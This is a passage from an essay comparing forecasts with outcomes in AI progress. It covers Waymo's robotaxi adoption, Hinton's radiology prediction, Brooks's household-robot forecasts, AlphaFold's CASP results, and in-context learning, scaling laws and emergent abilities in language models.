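Ride counts give a rough idea of the share since then. Waymo passed 100,000 rides a week in the summer of 2024, according to a news report on the website Human Progress, so about 150,000 is a fair guess for the end of that year. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reprints Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets, which put roughly 2,100 of its 3,600 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere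 are as busy as California's, the national total was about 610,000 rides a week. That is four times the figure for late 2024, which would raise the share from 0.27% to about 1.1%.

That is almost exactly where annual doubling would put the share in late 2026. For the experts to be right, driverless cars would have to give about four million rides a week throughout 2027. At the present rate of around 170 rides per car a week, that would take about 24,000 cars, between six and seven times Waymo's September fleet. We won't know for certain until the end of 2027, but the experts' forecast looks very likely to be an overestimate. Waymo may also miss its own 2026 target of a million rides a week, reported by Oh in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

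The national average combines places with very different shares. Uber and Lyft together make 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to Donnelly, so Waymo's share there is already between 5 and 6%. For the country as a whole, Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* projects about 8% in 2030, far below the experts' 20%.

### Why the cars took so long

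Cars could drive themselves in ordinary conditions long before anyone could hail one. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He also recalls a safe trip in one of Google's cars on a Californian freeway in 2012. Making the cars reliable when something unusual happened took much longer.

Even measuring that reliability is slow. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash on each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need (1 − p)ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p miles, or 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles by September 2026, according to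 Waymo (2026). Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner, and the company estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes with injuries so far.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a member of staff to confirm. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Many cars running the same software can get stuck for the same reason at the same time, which is less likely with human drivers.

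Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents (Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they had driven into work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Mayland had allowed for this kind of setback.

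Regulation therefore slows the rollout but can't explain most of the missed dates. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, but Tesla's small fleet in Austin still relied on safety monitors in December 2025 (S&P Global Mobility, 2025).

Cost matters more now that the cars work. Waymo pays staff to advise cars that get stuck, and gig workers receive about $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Hubbard adds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise treats the technology as proven and attributes its slow spread to the cost of software, local set-up and expansion.

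### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton helped invent deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. At a conference in 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. The New Republic and many others have quoted his next sentence: "It's just completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do ..." He reasoned that software could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees.

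He also said "it might be ten years", which would move the deadline from 2021 to late 2026. The podcast Data Skeptic includes this hedge, but many retellings leave it out.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice about training. The advice turned out badly. American programmes offered a record 1,208 residency posts in radiology in 2025, and vacancies were at an all-time high. The average income was $520,000, more than 48% above its 2015 level. The Mayo Clinic has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Training takes about five years after medical school, so a doctor who started in 2016 despite Hinton's advice would have qualified around 2021 and entered a profession short of staff.

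The prediction about images was more accurate, but still too optimistic. Gans draws on an article by Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image. A model might check a chest scan for lung nodules or rib fractures, or score the calcium in the coronary arteries. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would get a list of separate answers rather than a description of the whole image. The models work well where a hospital has plenty of clearly labelled examples. Many conditions are too rare for that, which is much the same difficulty that held up driverless cars.

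Other obstacles are unrelated to how well the software reads scans. A developer who retrains an approved model needs a new approval. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes to supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Gans and his co-authors studied the job before writing *Prediction Machines*, their 2018 book on the economics of AI, which forecast that people would keep five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term. They gave no probabilities, but their forecast has held up much better than Hinton's.

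In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also put his error at about a factor of three, which would change his five years to fifteen and move the date to 2031. The narrower claim about image analysis is easier to defend, but it was also supposed to come true by 2026 at the latest. If "completely obvious" meant a probability above 90%, the outcome counts as a surprise for Hinton even if he is given the full ten years he allowed as a hedge.

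### Robots in the home

In January 2018, Brooks also made forecasts about robots, with dates attached, and by mid-2026 most of the machines he described did not exist even as prototypes.

| Task | Brooks's forecast | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around almost any US home, with its stairs and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration |
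| Helping old people to wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one of these |
| Carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous hands on general sale | Between 2030 and 2040 | Not yet due |

None of these forecasts has failed, but Brooks says he was too optimistic about several. He had expected governments to fund basic research on care robots as populations aged, but they didn't.

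The makers of humanoid robots have promised far more. One chief executive expects them to be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million machines. At the end of 2025, according to Brooks, humanoids grasped objects slowly, usually in a simple pinch. Their batteries lasted minutes, and they couldn't get up after a fall. When companies publicly demonstrated them handling objects, a person was controlling them remotely. Several company leaders told the Wall Street Journal that December that the field was overhyped.

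Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company Robust AI makes warehouse robots on wheels and an earlier one sold humanoids without legs. But he describes specific engineering problems. A car has three main controls (steering, engine and brakes), while a humanoid has to coordinate around 80 joints and falls over if it gets them wrong. Industrial robots must also have a red button that cuts power to the motors. Pressing it on a robot that balances on two legs could make the robot fall on someone nearby.

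The household robots that have succeeded do one simple job. A company that Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, mostly to people who can put up with a missed corner.

### Late ability and late adoption

| | Ability in ordinary cases | Reliability in rare cases | Regulation and cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Present by 2012 | The main delay until the early 2020s, and still a problem | The main limits on growth now | Fast where cars are available |
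| Reading scans | Good for single findings, late for whole images | Late, for lack of examples | New approvals and insurers' caution add delay | Mostly as an aid to radiologists |
| Household humanoids | Late | Late | Safety rules are an obstacle, but a secondary one | Little yet to adopt |

Whether a slow rollout counts against a forecast depends on what the forecaster predicted. One useful test is whether the forecast would have failed even with immediate regulatory approval and unlimited money. Lyft's forecast for 2021 would have, because its president misjudged what the technology could do. No company in 2021 had cars that could drive themselves around most American cities.

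The early forecasts of driverless cars were wrong about the ability as well as the rollout. Cars were completing ordinary trips by 2012, but driving also includes coping with a dark traffic light or a closed lane, and a person who could drive only when nothing unusual happened wouldn't get a licence. Someone who saw a smooth test ride and predicted driverless taxis within a few years had mistaken the easy part of driving for the whole task.

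The panel's 7.3% for 2027 is a different kind of forecast, because Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers in several cities when the experts made it in 2025. If the share turns out to be around 2%, the main reason will be that companies couldn't build cars, hire support staff and win over city governments fast enough. The experts would have overestimated adoption, but that would be little evidence about whether they understood the technology.

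Hinton's forecast combined a claim about how well software would read images with a claim about the need for radiologists. The growing number of radiologists doesn't refute the claim about images, because a hospital could need more of them even if software read every scan better than they did. The evidence against that claim is that nine years later, the software still handled only one narrow question at a time. Humanoid robots are a simpler case, because no company could supply a general household helper even if every family wanted one.

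Brooks thinks forecasters mix up processes that run at different speeds. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks answered that people in every earlier wave had also believed their time was different. That is a good reason for caution, but his main examples of slow adoption are an operating system and a car, neither of which could help build its successor.

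## Protein structure prediction, 2018 to 2026

Protein structure prediction is the best-known scientific problem that AI solved earlier than specialists expected. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 main kinds, and it folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does, but a gene gives only the order, or sequence, of the amino acids. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence alone should determine the shape. Calculating the shape is difficult because there are so many possibilities. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites an estimate of 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein.

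Laboratories can measure a protein's shape directly, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. *Know when to fold ’em* (Kahn, 2020) cites an estimate of about 12 months and $120,000 per protein. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, a public database, held about 170,000 structures, while biologists knew the sequences of about 180 million proteins.

### A blind test every two years

In 1994 the biologist John Moult co-founded CASP, a contest in protein structure prediction held every two years. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, but haven't made public. They send out the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions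 with the laboratory structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible and check how far each amino acid is from its true position. They do this with four tolerances, measured in ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of most atoms), and take the average:

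GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 40% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 70.

Random predictions score about 20, and a score of 50 means the overall shape is roughly right. Above about 90, a prediction is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Few predictions are likely to score much higher, because the measurements contain errors too.

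Some targets resemble proteins with known structures, which a program can use as templates. The hardest targets have no such template, and there was little progress on them for years. The table combines the best team's scores, from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), with figures from Kryshtafovych and colleagues on a related task, predicting which distant parts of the chain touch. Its source for the years of little progress is *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP.

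| Contest | Best team's GDT on the hardest targets | Accuracy of the most confident contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | Roughly flat | About 20% |
| 2014 | Slight improvement | About 20% |
| 2016 | About 40 | Just under 50% |
| 2018 | Just under 60 | About 70% |
| 2020 | 87 | No further improvement |

Even across all targets, including the easier ones, the best median score rose only from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002 and then stalled, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. The organisers nearly abandoned the contest before 2014, as Crow reports in *Go with the fold*.

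### How AlphaFold worked in 2018

The progress after 2014 came from using evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a compensating mutation in the other to keep the protein working. Biologists can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for positions that change together. Those positions are probably close in the folded shape, even if they are far apart along the chain.

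Earlier programs used this evidence to predict whether each pair of amino acids was in contact, yes or no. AlphaFold, DeepMind's entry in 2018, used a neural network to give each pair a probability for every range of distances. It then searched for the shape that best fitted all these probabilities. Leaving out some corrections, it looked for the shape x with the lowest value of

V(x) = − Σ log p(d)

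where d is the distance between two amino acids in that shape, p(d) is the probability the network gave that distance, and the sum covers all pairs. Suppose the network gives a pair a 60% chance of being about 6 ångströms apart and a 5% chance of being about 12 apart. Using natural logarithms, a shape that puts them 6 apart adds 0.5 to V, and one that puts them 12 apart adds 3.0. The program started with a rough shape and kept adjusting it in whichever direction lowered V.

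AlphaFold had the best score on 25 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next team had the best score on three. AlQuraishi calculated that its improvement over the previous contest was about 1.8 times what the recent trend implied. The method was less of a departure, since the computer scientist Jinbo Xu had independently thought of predicting distances and published the idea a few weeks before the results.

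### What specialists had predicted

Recorded forecasts are scarce, so the claim that AI surprised biologists here rests mostly on testimony. The clearest forecast is from AlQuraishi, who wrote in December 2018 that if the trend continued, with AlphaFold's gain included, the problem might count as solved "in two CASPs, i.e. four years". By solved he meant getting the overall shape right, with an average GDT of about 85. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and thought some people had left the 2018 contest too optimistic. He pointed out that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, so the boost from its engineering might not be repeated.

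Other statements from before 2020 are vaguer and disagree with one another. A journal asked Dill, Ozkan and colleagues when the protein folding problem would be solved. Their paper, *The protein folding problem* (2007), gave no date and argued that the central questions had already been answered. The following year *Science* ran an article headed "Problem Solved* (*sort of)", according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*. After the 2018 contest, the team behind Foldit, a protein-folding computer game, wrote in *AlphaFold* that structure prediction was "still far from" solved. Crow found that some researchers expected a solution "pretty soon".

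Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, made the boldest prediction. In March 2016, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a film crew recorded him telling a colleague that DeepMind could solve protein folding: "I am sure we can do that now." He gave no date, so we cannot tell whether the result came sooner than he expected, but he was right that DeepMind could do it.

### What AlphaFold 2 changed

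After 2018, DeepMind's team spent three months trying to improve AlphaFold but made no progress. It then designed a new system, AlphaFold 2.

1. The program searches databases for proteins related to the target and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. Earlier methods reduced this table to statistics about pairs of columns. AlphaFold 2 keeps the whole table, so it can also pick up patterns that involve three or more positions.
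2. It makes a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target, to hold what it has worked out about how the two are placed.
3. A neural network updates both tables many times, using each to improve the other. It relies on a technique called attention, in which the network calculates how much weight to give each piece of information when it updates another. It can largely ignore a row that turns out to be unrelated to the target, for example.
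4. A further network turns the result into coordinates for the atoms, along with an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is.
5. The program feeds the structure and both tables back into the network and repeats the process to refine its answer.

Outputting coordinates directly matters because separately predicted distances can contradict one another. If atom A is 5 ångströms from atom B, and B is 5 from atom C, then A can't be 20 from C. The 2018 system needed a separate procedure to reconcile such conflicts. In AlphaFold 2, training compares the final structure with the real one and adjusts every stage of the calculation to reduce the difference.

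In November 2019 a DeepMind researcher, Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, tested the new system on about 50 recently published structures. According to Kahn, the results were so good that she assumed some of the answers had been included in the training data by mistake. She and her colleagues spent days looking for such an error and found none.

### The result and how early it was

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues report that other teams did better on only four of the 96 targets. Moult, too, suspected an error at first. He asked Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, to try the system on a protein whose structure Lupas had failed to work out for almost a decade. Using AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, Lupas worked out the structure from his old X-ray data within half an hour.

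Afterwards, the biologist and Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Janet Thornton, a former CASP assessor, said in *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (Scientific American) that she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime. Neither comment can be checked against an earlier forecast.

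In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid," and rejected the suggestion that he had predicted it. But in 2018 he had forecast a score of 85 on the hardest targets for 2022. The fair comparison is with AlphaFold2's 87.0 on those targets, rather than its headline score of 92.4. The result was therefore about what he had forecast, two years early. He was further off about fine detail. He recalls that he hadn't expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, and that he might have thought it impossible without simulating the physics, though he didn't write this down at the time.

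One of the organisers' decisions suggests that they made the same mistake about physics. In 2008 they added a category to CASP for refining rough predictions, assuming that atomic accuracy would require physical simulation. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this assumption now looks wrong. No refined prediction in 2020 was as accurate as AlphaFold 2's direct predictions.

A rough extrapolation suggests that AlphaFold 2 arrived about five years ahead of the earlier trend, which is close to AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs. If the gain of nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2018 was 1.8 times the expected gain, the earlier trend was about 10 points per contest. At that rate, scores would have risen from 40 points in 2016 to 87 in about 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the trend's starting point, though, since extrapolating from the flat years before 2012 would have predicted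 almost no progress.

AlQuraishi gave no probabilities, so the result can't be shown to meet the 10% standard for a surprise. He clearly underestimated progress, by two years in his written forecast and by more in his unwritten one.

### Which problem was solved

Moult's committee declared the problem solved for single proteins. The word "solved" started an argument, partly because "protein folding" covers several questions. In 2007, Dill and colleagues had separated three: which forces hold the shape together, how to predict the shape from the sequence, and how the chain finds its shape so quickly. AlphaFold 2 answered only the second.

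Some critics said it hadn't fully answered even that, because it uses the sequences of related proteins and a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that accuracy on the hardest targets no longer fell when there were fewer related sequences to compare. DeepMind's larger tests did find some loss of accuracy with fewer than about 30 related sequences, but many of those predictions were still good. This was an improvement on the 2018 system, which had trouble when there were fewer related sequences.

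The other objection is that AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished shape but reveals little about how the chain folds into it. AlQuraishi accepted this, and thought the folding process might take five, ten or a hundred years to explain. He expected most of the other gaps, such as predicting the shapes of several proteins joined together, to require engineering, possibly a lot of it, but no fundamental discovery.

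So far he has been right about these joined proteins, which biologists call complexes. Predictions of them improved little in the 2020 contest, but by 2022 the success rate had risen from 31% to 90%, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. Some predictions still failed badly, including one for a large protein that scored only 24. In July 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every catalogued protein. AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, extended the method to proteins combined with other molecules such as DNA and RNA.

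Predicting how proteins move has proved harder. Many proteins change shape as they work, and *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* notes that the AlphaFold systems can't simulate these changes or show how proteins behave inside a cell. In late 2025, a CASP working group on proteins with several shapes was still discussing physics-based methods. Models have much less data to learn from on these changes, because experiments usually record a protein in one shape.

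### What made the task suitable for AI

The Protein Data Bank was an unusually valuable set of examples. Measuring its 170,000 structures again would cost about $20 billion, at $120,000 each. DeepMind needed these examples because self-play, which had worked for Go, can't reveal a protein's real shape. Researchers can check a predicted structure only if a laboratory has already measured that protein.

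More data explains little of the jump between 2018 and 2020. Laboratories added 15,436 structures in 2020, according to an essay on Metaculus, so the database grew by only about a fifth between the two contests. Training also used a modest amount of computing, a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. Most of the improvement must have come from the design of the system.

CASP's score and blind tests also helped by exposing weak methods quickly. Before 1994, methods that looked good in their inventors' papers often failed on other proteins. CASP could compare every leading method in one summer, using about 100 proteins, while testing the safety of a driverless car takes far more time and data. Mistakes in predicting structures also did less harm. When AlphaFold 2 gives low confidence to part of a structure, a biologist can check that part in the laboratory, but a driverless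 car at a traffic light that is out has to respond right away.

A forecaster could not have predicted the timing of the breakthrough from the database, the score or the contest, because all three existed throughout the flat years. The number of known sequences also grew enormously between 2000 and 2014, but contact predictions did not improve. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that organisation was part of the problem. The other teams together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but they were small and competed with one another. DeepMind put about 20 people on a single system and combined knowledge of proteins with more experience of deep learning than any academic group had.

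## In-context learning and other abilities of language models, 2019 to 2026

From about 2019, language models learned to do many things that nobody had thought to test for. The most important of these abilities is in-context learning, which means doing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the input. Researchers therefore had no earlier trend in scores for these abilities, whereas protein researchers had one from a contest before AlphaFold.

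Here is a short prompt, the text a user gives to a model:

```
t!a.b/l,e = table
r.i-v!e/r = river
g,a!r.d/e-n =
```

A model with this ability continues with "garden". The prompt contains no instructions, and the puzzle probably wasn't in the model's training data. The model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) stay as they were when training ended, so the examples don't affect its response to the next user's prompt.

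Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. For each new task, developers took a model trained on general text and trained it further on a separate set of labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands.

### What GPT-2 could already do

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain why they thought such a model might learn other tasks. People perform tasks in ordinary writing, for example by quoting a French sentence and then translating it, so a model that predicts such text well enough has to be able to translate.

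GPT-2 could translate from examples in its prompt, but badly. Its developers gave it pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence to translate. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Even these scores surprised the developers, who had removed non-English pages from the training text and left only about 10 megabytes of French.

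When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, GPT-2 wrote a summary that scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. They judged its performance without task-specific training far from usable.

### GPT-3 and the effect of size

OpenAI then built a model over a hundred times larger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-3. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then tested each one with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the input, usually 10 to 100. They call the last setting few-shot learning.

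The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the few-shot setting on four of the tasks.

| Parameters | Adding two-digit numbers | Removing stray symbols from a word | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Reversing the letters of a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 4.2 | 32.1 | 0.2 |
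| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 6.6 | 42.3 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 11.0 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 0.4 |

Trivia scores climb steadily, and a forecaster who had seen the first five rows could have predicted the rest fairly well. Addition scores hardly improve until the models reach about 7 billion parameters, then jump, and no model learned to reverse words.

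The examples in the prompt affect accuracy. On the stray-symbol task, GPT-3 was right 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Smaller models gained less from examples and could do worse with them. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format cut the smallest model's accuracy from 43% to 22% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%.

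GPT-3 seems to have calculated its answers to addition problems rather than memorised them. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes typical of calculation, such as forgetting to carry a one. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it picked up in training. Artificial puzzles like the one with stray symbols are the best evidence for learning from the prompt, since web pages are unlikely to contain them.

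GPT-3 could also write short news stories when given a headline and a few sample articles. About 80 readers told these stories apart from human ones only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But GPT-3 scored close to chance on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### How a model learns from its prompt

The best-understood mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, a type of attention head. Language models, like AlphaFold 2, use attention. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

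*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of the sequence A B C A B, where the likely next token is C. In a small model, two kinds of attention head together predict C.

1. In an early layer, a head copies to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of C now carries a record that B came before it.
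2. In a later layer, an induction head starts from the final B and looks for an earlier position with a record of B. It finds C.
3. The induction head copies C forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to C as the next token.

Copying alone would not solve the stray-symbol puzzle, because "garden" appears nowhere in the prompt. Larger models seem to use more abstract versions of the same process. In three models of three to four billion parameters, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies heads that work like induction heads but match the class of an example instead of an exact token. Earlier work found that a few heads carry a compact description of the task from the examples to the point where the model answers.

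Researchers can test whether induction heads matter by switching them off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that doing so reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a task with artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance fell sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The task used repeating sequences, which induction heads handle well, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads also explain how models do arithmetic.

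Other accounts describe what the calculation achieves rather than which parts of the model perform it. According to the short review in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), some researchers see in-context learning as an implicit form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. On this view, processing the examples has much the same effect as a little extra training, though the weights don't change. Others compare it to error-driven learning in humans, in which rarer items have more influence. These accounts could be true along with the one about induction heads.

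### Whether anyone predicted it

Radford and colleagues came closest to a prediction when they speculated that "a language model with sufficient capacity" would begin to infer and perform the tasks it encountered in text. They were right about the direction, but they gave no date, score or model size. They published the speculation together with the GPT-2 results that supported it, so it can count as a forecast only for larger models.

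Some experts expected less. In April 2020, Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best models had recently added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. They argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". A month later, Brown and colleagues quoted those words in the GPT-3 paper and reported that GPT-3 had beaten the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. Bisk and colleagues gave an opinion about research strategy without a probability, so the result can't count as a surprise by the 10% standard.

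The other evidence is surprise expressed after the fact. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls GPT-3's behaviour surprising and says it was mostly absent in GPT-2. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, says ChatGPT seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away. It doesn't name those people or say when they thought so.

In-context learning was therefore not forecast, so the error can't be measured in years. Rémi Coulom's forecast for Go was off by eight years, but in-context learning has no predicted date to compare with the actual one. The actual date is also unclear, because GPT-2 could already translate from examples in 2019, though badly.

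A forecaster in 2019 could have extrapolated from the published results on Natural Questions. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly, and its smallest version, with 117 million parameters, answered about 0.8%. From these two results, a model with 175 billion parameters should score about 10% if every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, or about 87% if every tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. GPT-3, which has that many parameters, scored 29.9%. A reasonable forecast could have been far too low or far too high, so we cannot assume that a forecast made in 2019 would have been an underestimate.

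Lists of unpredicted abilities also leave out the failures, such as GPT-3's inability to reverse the letters of a word, a task a child can do.

### The average was predictable

A language model's loss did follow a forecast closely. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a 25% chance, its loss on the token is 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69.

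In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that loss falls along a simple curve as models grow. With enough training text,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Similar curves, with different exponents, hold for the amount of text and the amount of compute. Researchers call them scaling laws.

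Kaplan and colleagues had fitted these curves to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, then extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found only a slight departure from it. The trend was a recorded forecast about AI that proved accurate far beyond the range of the data behind it.

It was little help in predicting what the models would be able to do, however, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. For example, one token in a million might be the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it 80%, its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.2. The average over all tokens falls by only about 0.000004, so a model can learn arithmetic without any visible bend in the loss curve.

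Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which new technologies are behind it. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the scaling laws hold, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made this contrast their main subject. They compare it to the weather, since a daily temperature is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their three examples come from different models:

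| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, the multiple-choice exam (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (a Google model) | 6% of attempts correct at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

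They also point out that users can type in anything, a problem no graph would solve. A company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, and players found they could steer it to any topic. Developers may not learn about an ability, harmful or not, until someone happens to try the right input.

### Are the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave these jumps the name most researchers now use in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that nobody can therefore predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, scores stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level.

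This definition is based on the shape of a graph, not on what forecasters expected. Researchers also use "emergence" loosely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of about 100 papers, most of which use it to mean that an ability appears discontinuously, which is a stronger claim than Wei and colleagues make.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might be an illusion created by how researchers score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. A model's score may therefore jump as it grows, even though the probability it gives to each correct token rises smoothly.

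If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰, as with a task of ten such steps.

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The left-hand column rises in equal steps, but the step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the exact-match score from 11% to 60%. A researcher who looked only at the right-hand column would think a new ability had appeared.

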